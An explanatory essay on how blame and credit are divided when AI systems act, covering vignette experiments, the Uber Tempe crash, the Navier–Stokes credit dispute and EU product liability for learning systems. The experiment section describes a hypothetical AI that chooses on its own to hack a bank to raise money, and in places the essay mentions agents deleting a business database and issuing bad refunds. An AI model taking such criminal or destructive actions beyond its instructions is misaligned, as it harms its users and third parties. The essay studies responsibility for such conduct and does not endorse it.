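|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
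| User asks for money, AI's two parts described separately | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | not in story |

Ratings of causal responsibility followed much the same pattern. Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hack, although the AI carried it out, but they saw the AI as the main cause when he only asked it to "generate money quickly". Giving the AI more freedom than that made no difference. When the AI chose its own goal, Brown had only told it about his political ambitions and his need for campaign funds, yet participants blamed him as much as when he had asked for money. These ratings seem too coarse to distinguish a careless request from a harmless conversation.

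People blamed the human more when the roles were swapped. When an AI told Brown to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank, people rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. They rated the AI's blame for making the vague request at 26, about half of Brown's rating when he had made it.

When the story included a developer, participants blamed the user less, but not the AI. In the version where Brown asked only for money, his blame rating fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's barely changed. Brown's rating fell even though the new story gave participants an extra reason to blame him. He had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said it expected users to supervise the AI.

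Participants did not accept the developer's ignorance as an excuse either. They judged a developer that had seen the danger in its own tests better able to foresee the harm than one that had tested too little (81 versus 62), but they blamed the two about equally. As far as public opinion goes, this gives companies one less reason to avoid a test that might reveal a danger.

The last version in the table is the least reassuring. No additional person had acted, and the researchers had only described the inside of the AI system in more detail, yet Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28. A lawyer could exploit this by explaining the technology at length. Splitting a contributor also lowered the others' shares in the Shapley calculation, but only because those shares had to add up to a fixed total.

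Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. The results do show that observers almost always find someone to blame, but not whether anyone deserves that blame. In these stories, people also put part of the blame on a machine that can't answer for anything.

### The moral crumple zone

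*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term that Porter and colleagues later borrowed for operators who are blamed despite having had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Companies may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

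One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began. Newspapers still reported "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to considering their actions in isolation from those of the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

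Elish, writing before it was clear whether the safety driver would face charges, opens with the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The self-driving test car hit her as she crossed a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

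The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the system failed. Authorities say she was watching a television show on a phone. Her lawyers say the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program that Uber's employees used for work.

Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, says the company had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash. Investigators also found that the team running the tests had no formal safety plan. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the NTSB said the software did not address "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

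Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that a crash was bound to happen with only one person in the car. The NTSB had found that her failure to monitor the road was the main cause, and that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its drivers contributed.

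Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car becomes dangerous. If not, a driver who was watching but reacted too slowly would have a good defence. Vasquez could have looked up before the system detected anything, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, and she deserved some blame. Elish's idea fits the case better as an explanation of why so little blame reached anyone else.

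### Whether the experiments support Elish

The loan studies support part of Elish's argument. People held a human more responsible simply because the human worked beside an AI, with no evidence that the human had done anything wrong. People may therefore already be inclined to agree when a company blames an accident on "user error", as Amazon did.

But Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that this inclination is weak once people hear about someone else involved. In their scenario closest to the Tempe case, Brown goes shopping instead of supervising, and the developer has skimped on safety tests. Participants rated Brown's blame at 36 and the developer's at 82. In Tempe, Vasquez was convicted of a crime for failing to watch the road, and the company wasn't charged. The comparison is loose, because Vasquez was paid to watch the road and someone died. The jury in the Tesla case also heard about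 the maker in detail, but still assigned two thirds of the responsibility to an inattentive driver.

The experiments give some support to Elish's emphasis on news coverage. If early reports mention only the operator and the machine, readers are in the same position as the participants with the two-ended slider. But news coverage can't fully explain Tempe, since the NTSB's criticisms of Uber were public long before Vasquez pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have to choose a defendant and an offence they can prove, and it is usually easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's many decisions amount to a crime. The criminal law can therefore create a crumple zone that experiments on bystanders can't detect.

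### Why other studies find that people blame the machine

Carro and Lagnado list several earlier studies with conflicting results. In two studies involving self-driving cars, people blamed humans less than the systems. In another study, of everyday collaboration, people tended to hold the AI more responsible. But when a robot, a human and a corporation made the same decision in a farming story, people blamed the robot least.

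The conflict arises partly because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner. Carro and Lagnado compared the AI with the human in the same story. Both effects can occur together, as in the first loan study, where participants put most of the responsibility on the AI but still took more themselves than they did with a human colleague.

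The rest may depend on who seems to have made the choice. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI "took the initiative", and people blamed it. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't say whether the AI had done so, and people apparently assumed it was following someone's instructions. In a self-driving car, the person in the seat may look more like a passenger than a driver. If this is right, the extra blame for human teammates should shrink as the public gets used to agents that plan their own work. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the pattern might even reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority, but they haven't tested this.

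People may also judge differently when they have something to lose. Dong and Bocian (2024), cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. An employee who accepts blame in a real audit could lose their job, a risk that people accepting blame for an imaginary loan don't face.

### What a short story leaves out

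All participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and judged a team at a single moment. Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out each contribution, and Nyilasy and colleagues gave the two teammates a joint task that never changed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several professions, describes how the risks build up as a team works together. Poorly defined roles at the start cause confusion about who has authority. Later, people who mostly click buttons lose track of the situation, and long reliance on the system can erode the skills they would need to overrule it.

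With role fluidity, the week a story describes may largely determine whom participants blame. A story set in the refund agent's first week would make the team lead look like the one in control, while a story set a month later would probably lead participants to blame the agent more. Both stories would be accurate, but they would omit the day she typed "fine", the decision an investigator would most want to ask about.

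None of these experiments included an adaptive update either, so they don't show whether observers would excuse a person whose system changed overnight or expect that person to have noticed. Researchers could test this by giving one group only the final week's events and another group the full record, including the new model version. They could also give some groups a story with a good outcome, since all of these studies were about wrongdoing and people may divide credit differently from blame.

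## Who gets credit for mathematics done with AI

Credit for a good outcome can be as hard to place as blame for a bad one. In mathematics, for example, authors traditionally "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness", according to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a statement of principles with more than 4,400 signatories. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems, which separated discovery from responsibility, because a system can find a proof but can't take responsibility for its correctness.

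### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, and its official statement of the problem allows four versions. In versions A and B, the flow stays smooth. In C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

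On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D that agents running on an unreleased model had found, along with its own account of the work, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced results from his work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had shown that a smooth force can make the Euler equations break down. Those equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, and mathematicians saw them as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

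The two sides agree on a good deal. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and later connected the rumours with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It accepts that they solved the forced Euler problem first. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years using outside forces to make such equations break down. In its paper, OpenAI also places its proof in a line of work that includes theirs, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026).

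OpenAI's staff helped direct the agents' work. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and set some easier problems. After nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem with no outside force, staff moved agents from the other Clay problems, showed them the Euler result and later switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

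Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", as TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports. That is fair if "input" means mathematical ideas, since Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but not if it includes managing the work.

### What the two sides dispute

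It is unclear how much the rumours helped OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that they prompted the attempt, but the company says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of its Euler result. That result took about 50 hours, so OpenAI probably switched to Navier–Stokes on 3 or 4 September. Buckmaster first wrote to OpenAI on 3 September, in an email that named neither the problem nor the method. By then, he says, Alpöge had received tips that news of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI also says that when it contacted them on 6 September, the rumour had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes, which they had not. If its staff already believed this on 3 September, the false rumour may have helped them choose Navier–Stokes.

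Buckmaster also saw "a bright red flag" when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck saying that the two Euler proofs used totally different means, but adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's.

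A similar method is weak evidence of copying here, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was already known and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it gave some groups the versions of the problem that allow a force.

The angriest disagreement is about a call on 6 September. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author on OpenAI's work. They may be describing the same offer, since Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed that he alone write up its Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge the model. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Bubeck has apologised for asking this.

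The offer was odd on either account. Bubeck had already written to Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair, who hadn't seen the proof. OpenAI was treating credit as something it could give away. If Buckmaster had accepted, he would have put his name to a very long proof that he hadn't found.

### Whether the drafts could have reached the model

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the new model on them and says he got no answer. He doesn't claim that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts.

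The drafts could have helped only if the pair used accounts that OpenAI trains on. By default, OpenAI excludes business customers' data, but it may use data from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Live Science reported that it was unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. The text would also have had to reach the training data in time. The pair got their main result on 15 August, and OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August and was still training it in September, so the dates allow this but leave little time. The model would then have had to learn something useful from one set of drafts in an enormous quantity of text.

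OpenAI initially said that nobody had accessed the pair's data, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. De-identifying a draft removes the author's name but leaves the mathematical idea, which is what the author wants credit for.

The next evening OpenAI went further, saying "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes the August breakthrough, but the denial as worded doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts or drafts from earlier in the year. OpenAI may have been answering only the question reporters asked, but outsiders can't check even the narrower claim without the company's records.

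Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. It would need evidence that is mostly in OpenAI's hands.

| Question | Evidence that would help to settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was OpenAI allowed to train on the drafts? | The plan and privacy settings of each account, with dates | The pair and OpenAI |
| Did the drafts enter the training data? | Dated records of the data behind every model version used from 1 to 5 September | OpenAI |
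| Did they make a difference? | Repeated attempts with a model trained without them | OpenAI |
| Did staff steer the agents using what they had heard? | Dated prompts and staff messages | OpenAI |
| Did the agents come across the pair's work themselves? | The agents' logs and the stored copy of the internet | OpenAI |

The training records matter most. If they show that no draft was used in training, there is no need to ask whether the drafts made a difference. Testing that would mean repeating the effort, and OpenAI put the price of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million. A single repeat would also prove little either way. The agents' logs can't replace the training records, because they don't show where the model first learned an idea.

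### A paper whose authors disclaim the main ideas

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas in a paper they posted on 23 November were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The paper gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method takes time proportional to the size of the network and doesn't rely on random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades.

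Readers have to take their word for this, but people rarely lie to reduce their own credit. The statement is also useful because readers know to ask the authors about any puzzling step in the argument, and hiring committees know not to treat the paper as evidence that the authors invent algorithms.

Setting out the roles shows how differently the work was divided in each case.

| Role | Forced Euler result | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Spanning tree paper |
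|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Earlier mathematicians; Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the approach | The Clay Institute; OpenAI's staff chose to attempt it | Earlier computer scientists |
| Steering the work | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI's staff | The authors, but very little |
| Finding the argument | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with several models | About 10,000 agents | GPT-6.2 Astra |
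| Checking it | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with proof-checking software | GPT-6 Astra, with proof-checking software | The authors |
| Explaining it | Alpöge and Buckmaster, who published before they had finished | Mainly the system's own write-up | The authors |

Even the table can understate a contribution. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are not named as authors on either fluid result, but Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The table also makes the roles look more separate than they were. In the Euler work, a model wrote the first proof, and the two mathematicians then spent weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas by phone, which Tao found a refreshing change from AI-based communication.

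Credit for proving a result first and credit for proving it in a way people can understand may also go to different people. OpenAI said in September that its agents had solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, again with heavy help from AI, published a human-readable proof of that result, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

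### Who signs, and who answers for a mistake

OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans.

The best argument for a company's signature is that no one person did the work. Many people built the model, others ran it, and the company controlled the whole effort. A company also outlasts a project team, so it will probably still be there to correct or withdraw a paper in ten years. If the paper is wrong, OpenAI answers for it as a single body, which is the quickest strategy Bovens lists for the problem of many hands. But a reader puzzled by the proof can't use the signature to find someone who understands it, and judging by Bubeck's account, OpenAI's own team would have struggled to help.

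Listing Claude as an author is accurate when Claude found the argument. It stops people from taking credit for ideas they didn't have, and it warns readers that a machine did the work. However, it is the weakest convention when something goes wrong. Claude can answer questions about a proof, but it has no career to damage, and Anthropic may have replaced the version that wrote it. In practice Anthropic would have to take responsibility, so a paper signed by Claude ought to say that Anthropic stands behind it.

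The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, makes the human authors solely responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work. Its best argument is that credit and responsibility support each other, since people carefully check work that will carry their name. It also points out that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the people whose work they combine. Authors must therefore try to find those people, and say so if they can't. A human author can also answer questions about a proof. Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture connected with prime numbers, that existed only as computer code. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but noted that they at least had a human author to ask.

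The rule doesn't always identify an author, though. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, describes a Paul Erdős problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved after Liam Price prompted it. Various experts then verified the answer. Price, the experts and the model each have a claim to credit, but none of them did what authors normally do. Bachman, also in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects the growing number of AI proofs to dilute credit for human work anyway.

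Proof-checking software has changed which mistakes matter. Lean, the language used for both fluid results, lets a computer check every step, so a false step is very unlikely to survive. But the checked statement may differ slightly from the one in the paper, and Lean doesn't detect missing citations, so someone has to vouch that the statements match and the citations are complete.

The conventions conflict mainly because a paper's author line has to show both who answers for the paper and who or what did the work. A paper could instead use that line to name the people or company that will answer for it, and list separately who or what did each part. The spanning tree paper more or less did this. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require such detail, and itself opens by listing what GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, including reminding Kretschmer of forgotten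 words.

### Less credit, full blame

The spanning tree authors gave up credit for the ideas but would still have been blamed for a mistake. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people who use generative AI may earn less credit for good output while still taking full blame for bad output.

Credit and blame can be assigned differently without a double standard because they have different conditions. Credit usually depends on skill, effort or originality, most of which the model may have supplied, while blame can rest on simple carelessness. If the spanning tree method had been wrong, the fact that the model thought of it would not have excused people who had undertaken to verify it. But full blame goes too far when a careful user could not have caught the error, because blame still requires control and knowledge. Checking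 can also earn credit, especially when the proof is long and a machine wrote it badly.

*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful content without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with a personalised model trained on that person's earlier work. They generally gave more credit for using the personalised model than the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using either model than for using none.

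He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 knowledge workers about writing with a partner. The workers consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for an equivalent contribution. The credit an AI loses does not necessarily go to the person using it. In *People reduce workers' compensation for using artificial intelligence*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) found that participants paid workers less for using AI tools, even when the quality of the work was the same, because they thought those workers deserved less credit. This happened both in hypothetical cases and with real gig workers and real money.

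These studies address different questions, so their results can't be combined directly. But they suggest that when people work with AI, some of the credit they lose goes to no one rather than to the AI. Blame seems to follow a different pattern, since in the loan studies a person paired with an AI received more of it. An employee who starts using AI could therefore get less credit and more blame.

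### Rewarding people who work with AI

A manager who pays people less for using AI gives them a reason to hide it, so nobody knows which work needs extra checking. Paying purely for output is not much better, because a new model version can double the number of tickets the furniture shop closes without making the support team twice as good. The shop could compare the team's results with what the same model achieves on similar tickets with only basic instructions. That gives a rough idea of what the staff add, though it will miss rare disasters they prevent.

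People should also be rewarded for the work they can be blamed for. If the team lead answers for bad refunds, she should get some credit for the ones she stops. A bonus for every refund she stops would encourage her to refuse customers, so someone should review a sample of her decisions, including approvals. Likewise, a company that wants employees to sign for an agent's work should treat checking as a skilled part of the job.

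Mathematicians are already discussing how to judge people when papers are easy to produce. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that hiring should rely more on talks, discussion, mentoring and joint work, and less on papers alone. A company could similarly ask an employee to explain a piece of work and defend its weak points. This takes up senior people's time and favours good talkers, but an employee who doesn't understand the work will find it hard to do well.

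Early ideas also need some protection. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that a rumour can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to finish somebody else's project, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions. The same could happen inside a company if a colleague with a bigger computing budget can take a half-formed suggestion and quickly finish it. Keeping a dated note of who suggested what would take little effort, and part of the bonus should go to the person who made the suggestion.

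## How European and American law assign liability for systems that change

Someone injured by an AI system mainly needs to know who will pay, and a court can sometimes decide that without finding anyone at fault. The clearest example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the European market after 8 December 2026. (The published text first gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.)

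### Software as a product

Lawyers used to argue over whether software was a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive now treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The families in Raine v. OpenAI and the related California suits are still litigating the question.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove carelessness, so a company can be liable even if it tested its product for a year.

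A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may reasonably expect, or than the law requires. People know how safe to expect a kettle to be, but a court will have to work out what to expect of an AI agent, probably by looking at what competent makers achieve. The test may therefore end up closer to negligence than the phrase "liability without fault" suggests. The preamble to the EU law adds that a company can't make a dangerous product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as by children or people who aren't concentrating. This would weaken a defence that relied on terms of use.

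However, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because its maker could argue that the answer was information and the user could argue that the software that produced it was defective. The preamble lists AI systems as software but doesn't cover this situation.

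### Learning and updates

Under the directive, manufacturers can still argue in their defence that the product was not defective when they sold it, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change to the product, or if it can still supply updates. Most companies that sell access to an AI model can update it whenever they like, so they will rarely be able to avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

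A court must also consider how a product's ability to go on learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is still liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive imposes this liability even though it largely accepts Matthias's point that makers can't foresee what learning machines will do.

A manufacturer has a defence to liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Software can stay under a manufacturer's control for years, so the company may have to keep up with research published long after it released the product. How much the defence helps the maker of a learning system will depend on how broadly the court describes the defect, as in disputes about foreseeability.

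Companies don't have to keep improving their products, and a product isn't defective just because a better version exists. A customer who ignores a safety update may lose some compensation.

### Who becomes the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name, so a shop that puts its brand on another company's AI agent takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative, which matters because many leading models are American.

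Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law sometimes defines which changes are substantial. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk.

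An ordinary prompt would rarely meet these tests. Retraining a general chatbot to advise patients on medicine doses probably would, if the developer had never considered such a use. Whoever modifies the product can still escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part the modification didn't affect.

If continuous learning changes an AI system substantially, European Union law treats it as a new product from the moment of the change, which restarts the ten-year period in which people can normally claim. The many AI products already on sale remain under the 1985 rules. An ordinary update doesn't seem to bring them under the new rules, but a substantial modification probably does.

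### Access to the evidence

In most of the incidents described so far, the outsiders could not see the records they needed. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can get a court order for relevant evidence, and the company may have to compile new documents from its data if the existing ones aren't enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

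If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Failing to provide a log where the law requires one counts as not meeting such a requirement. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

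The most useful rule for people harmed by AI applies when the technology makes a case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the system works. The company can rebut any of the directive's presumptions, but will find that hard if it kept no usable record of its model versions and targets. The directive therefore gives companies a financial reason to keep a provenance record.

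### An injury with three causes

Suppose a piano teacher is recovering from a broken wrist and uses an exercise program built on another company's AI model. She tells it, "I'm playing in June, so push me." The program's seller has set it to maximise the number of exercises people complete. For weeks it asks about pain before suggesting a heavier weight. Then the model company releases a new version, which asks less often. The program moves her up two weights in three days, a tendon tears, and she drops the dumbbell on her tablet.

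Her instruction, the company's target and the update all contributed to the outcome, but the directive treats them differently. The target counts towards a defect because it is part of the program's design. The update also counts, because the program's seller had agreed to receive new versions of the model, which puts them within its control. The seller can't escape liability by pointing out that another company wrote them.

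Only her instruction can reduce her compensation, because a court may lower the award if the injured person was partly at fault. It might not do so here. Patients in a hurry are the expected users of such a program, and asking for a hard workout doesn't mean she agreed to be injured. A cautious court might take off 10%.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | €6,000 | Yes |
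| Income from cancelled lessons | €9,000 | Yes, because it results from the injury |
| Pain and suffering | €9,600 | If national law allows it |
| Tablet, used for lessons and films | €400 | Yes |
| Lesson recordings stored on the tablet | €2,000 | No, because she used the data for work |
| Subscription to the program | €120 | No, because it is the defective product itself |
| Tickets refunded by the concert hall | €12,000 | No, because this is a company's purely financial loss |

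The recoverable losses are €25,000, or €22,500 after the reduction. If her physiotherapist had typed the same instruction, she would get the full €25,000, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. Under that rule, the manufacturer in a case like Benavides v. Tesla would owe all of the compensation instead of a third.

She can claim the whole amount from the program's seller, or from the model company if the new version was itself defective, though she can't collect twice. The model company can reasonably argue that the new version wasn't defective, since asking fewer questions may be fine in most products. It also has a defence if the seller's design of the program caused the problem. She still has a reason to sue both companies, because the directive's disclosure rules apply to defendants, and only the model company can explain what changed in the new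 version.

If both are liable and the seller pays, it can try to recover part of the money from the model company under national law. Shapley values or similar calculations might help divide the amount at this stage, but she doesn't have to wait for the result. If one company goes bankrupt, the other bears the loss. Neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree with that firm not to seek repayment from it, which protects the small firm's finances without affecting her claim.

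### What stays uncovered

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. It also doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss in themselves, although other laws may.

These limits exclude most of the losses in the incidents described so far. The furniture shop couldn't recover its sixty refunds under the directive, and a European in Lemkin's position couldn't claim for a deleted business database. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because it is a company. A company that sells an agent for handling money faces little liability under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

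The EU excluded professional data from its liability rules to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, since one faulty update could wipe the files of thousands of businesses at once. Businesses can also negotiate contracts and buy insurance, though a furniture shop has little chance of negotiating with a large model company.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. By about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline.

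The delay matters because a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. If the piano teacher lives in a country that has missed the deadline, she has to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ somewhat, even once every country has one. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to reject the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. If a learning system develops a defect nobody could have discovered, its maker could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions for complex cases, and courts may have to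 decide whether the directive permits that.

### The AI Act and the directive the EU dropped

The directive deals with compensation after an injury, while the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties meant to prevent injuries. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices, have the heaviest duties.

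Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the furniture shop starts using its refund agent to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, probably without realizing it, and must handle the required risk management, documentation and testing. The original provider must give the shop the necessary information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

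The AI Act treats changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start more leniently, because they don't count as substantial modifications. The same is often true under the Product Liability Directive when the maker foresaw the change in its risk assessment. This encourages companies to think about updates in advance, but it could also tempt them to write very broad plans.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The resulting law cut back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive, since a claimant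 can't get a presumption of defect from a breach of safety rules that don't yet apply. Rules for general-purpose models are further along, though the fines they allow don't compensate anyone. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from the models' developers and fine them since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, explains in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

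The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care caused what the AI system did. It would also have let people harmed by high-risk systems obtain evidence about those systems. A job applicant rejected by a biased system might have used it, but must now rely on ordinary national law and prove that the company's breach caused the rejection.

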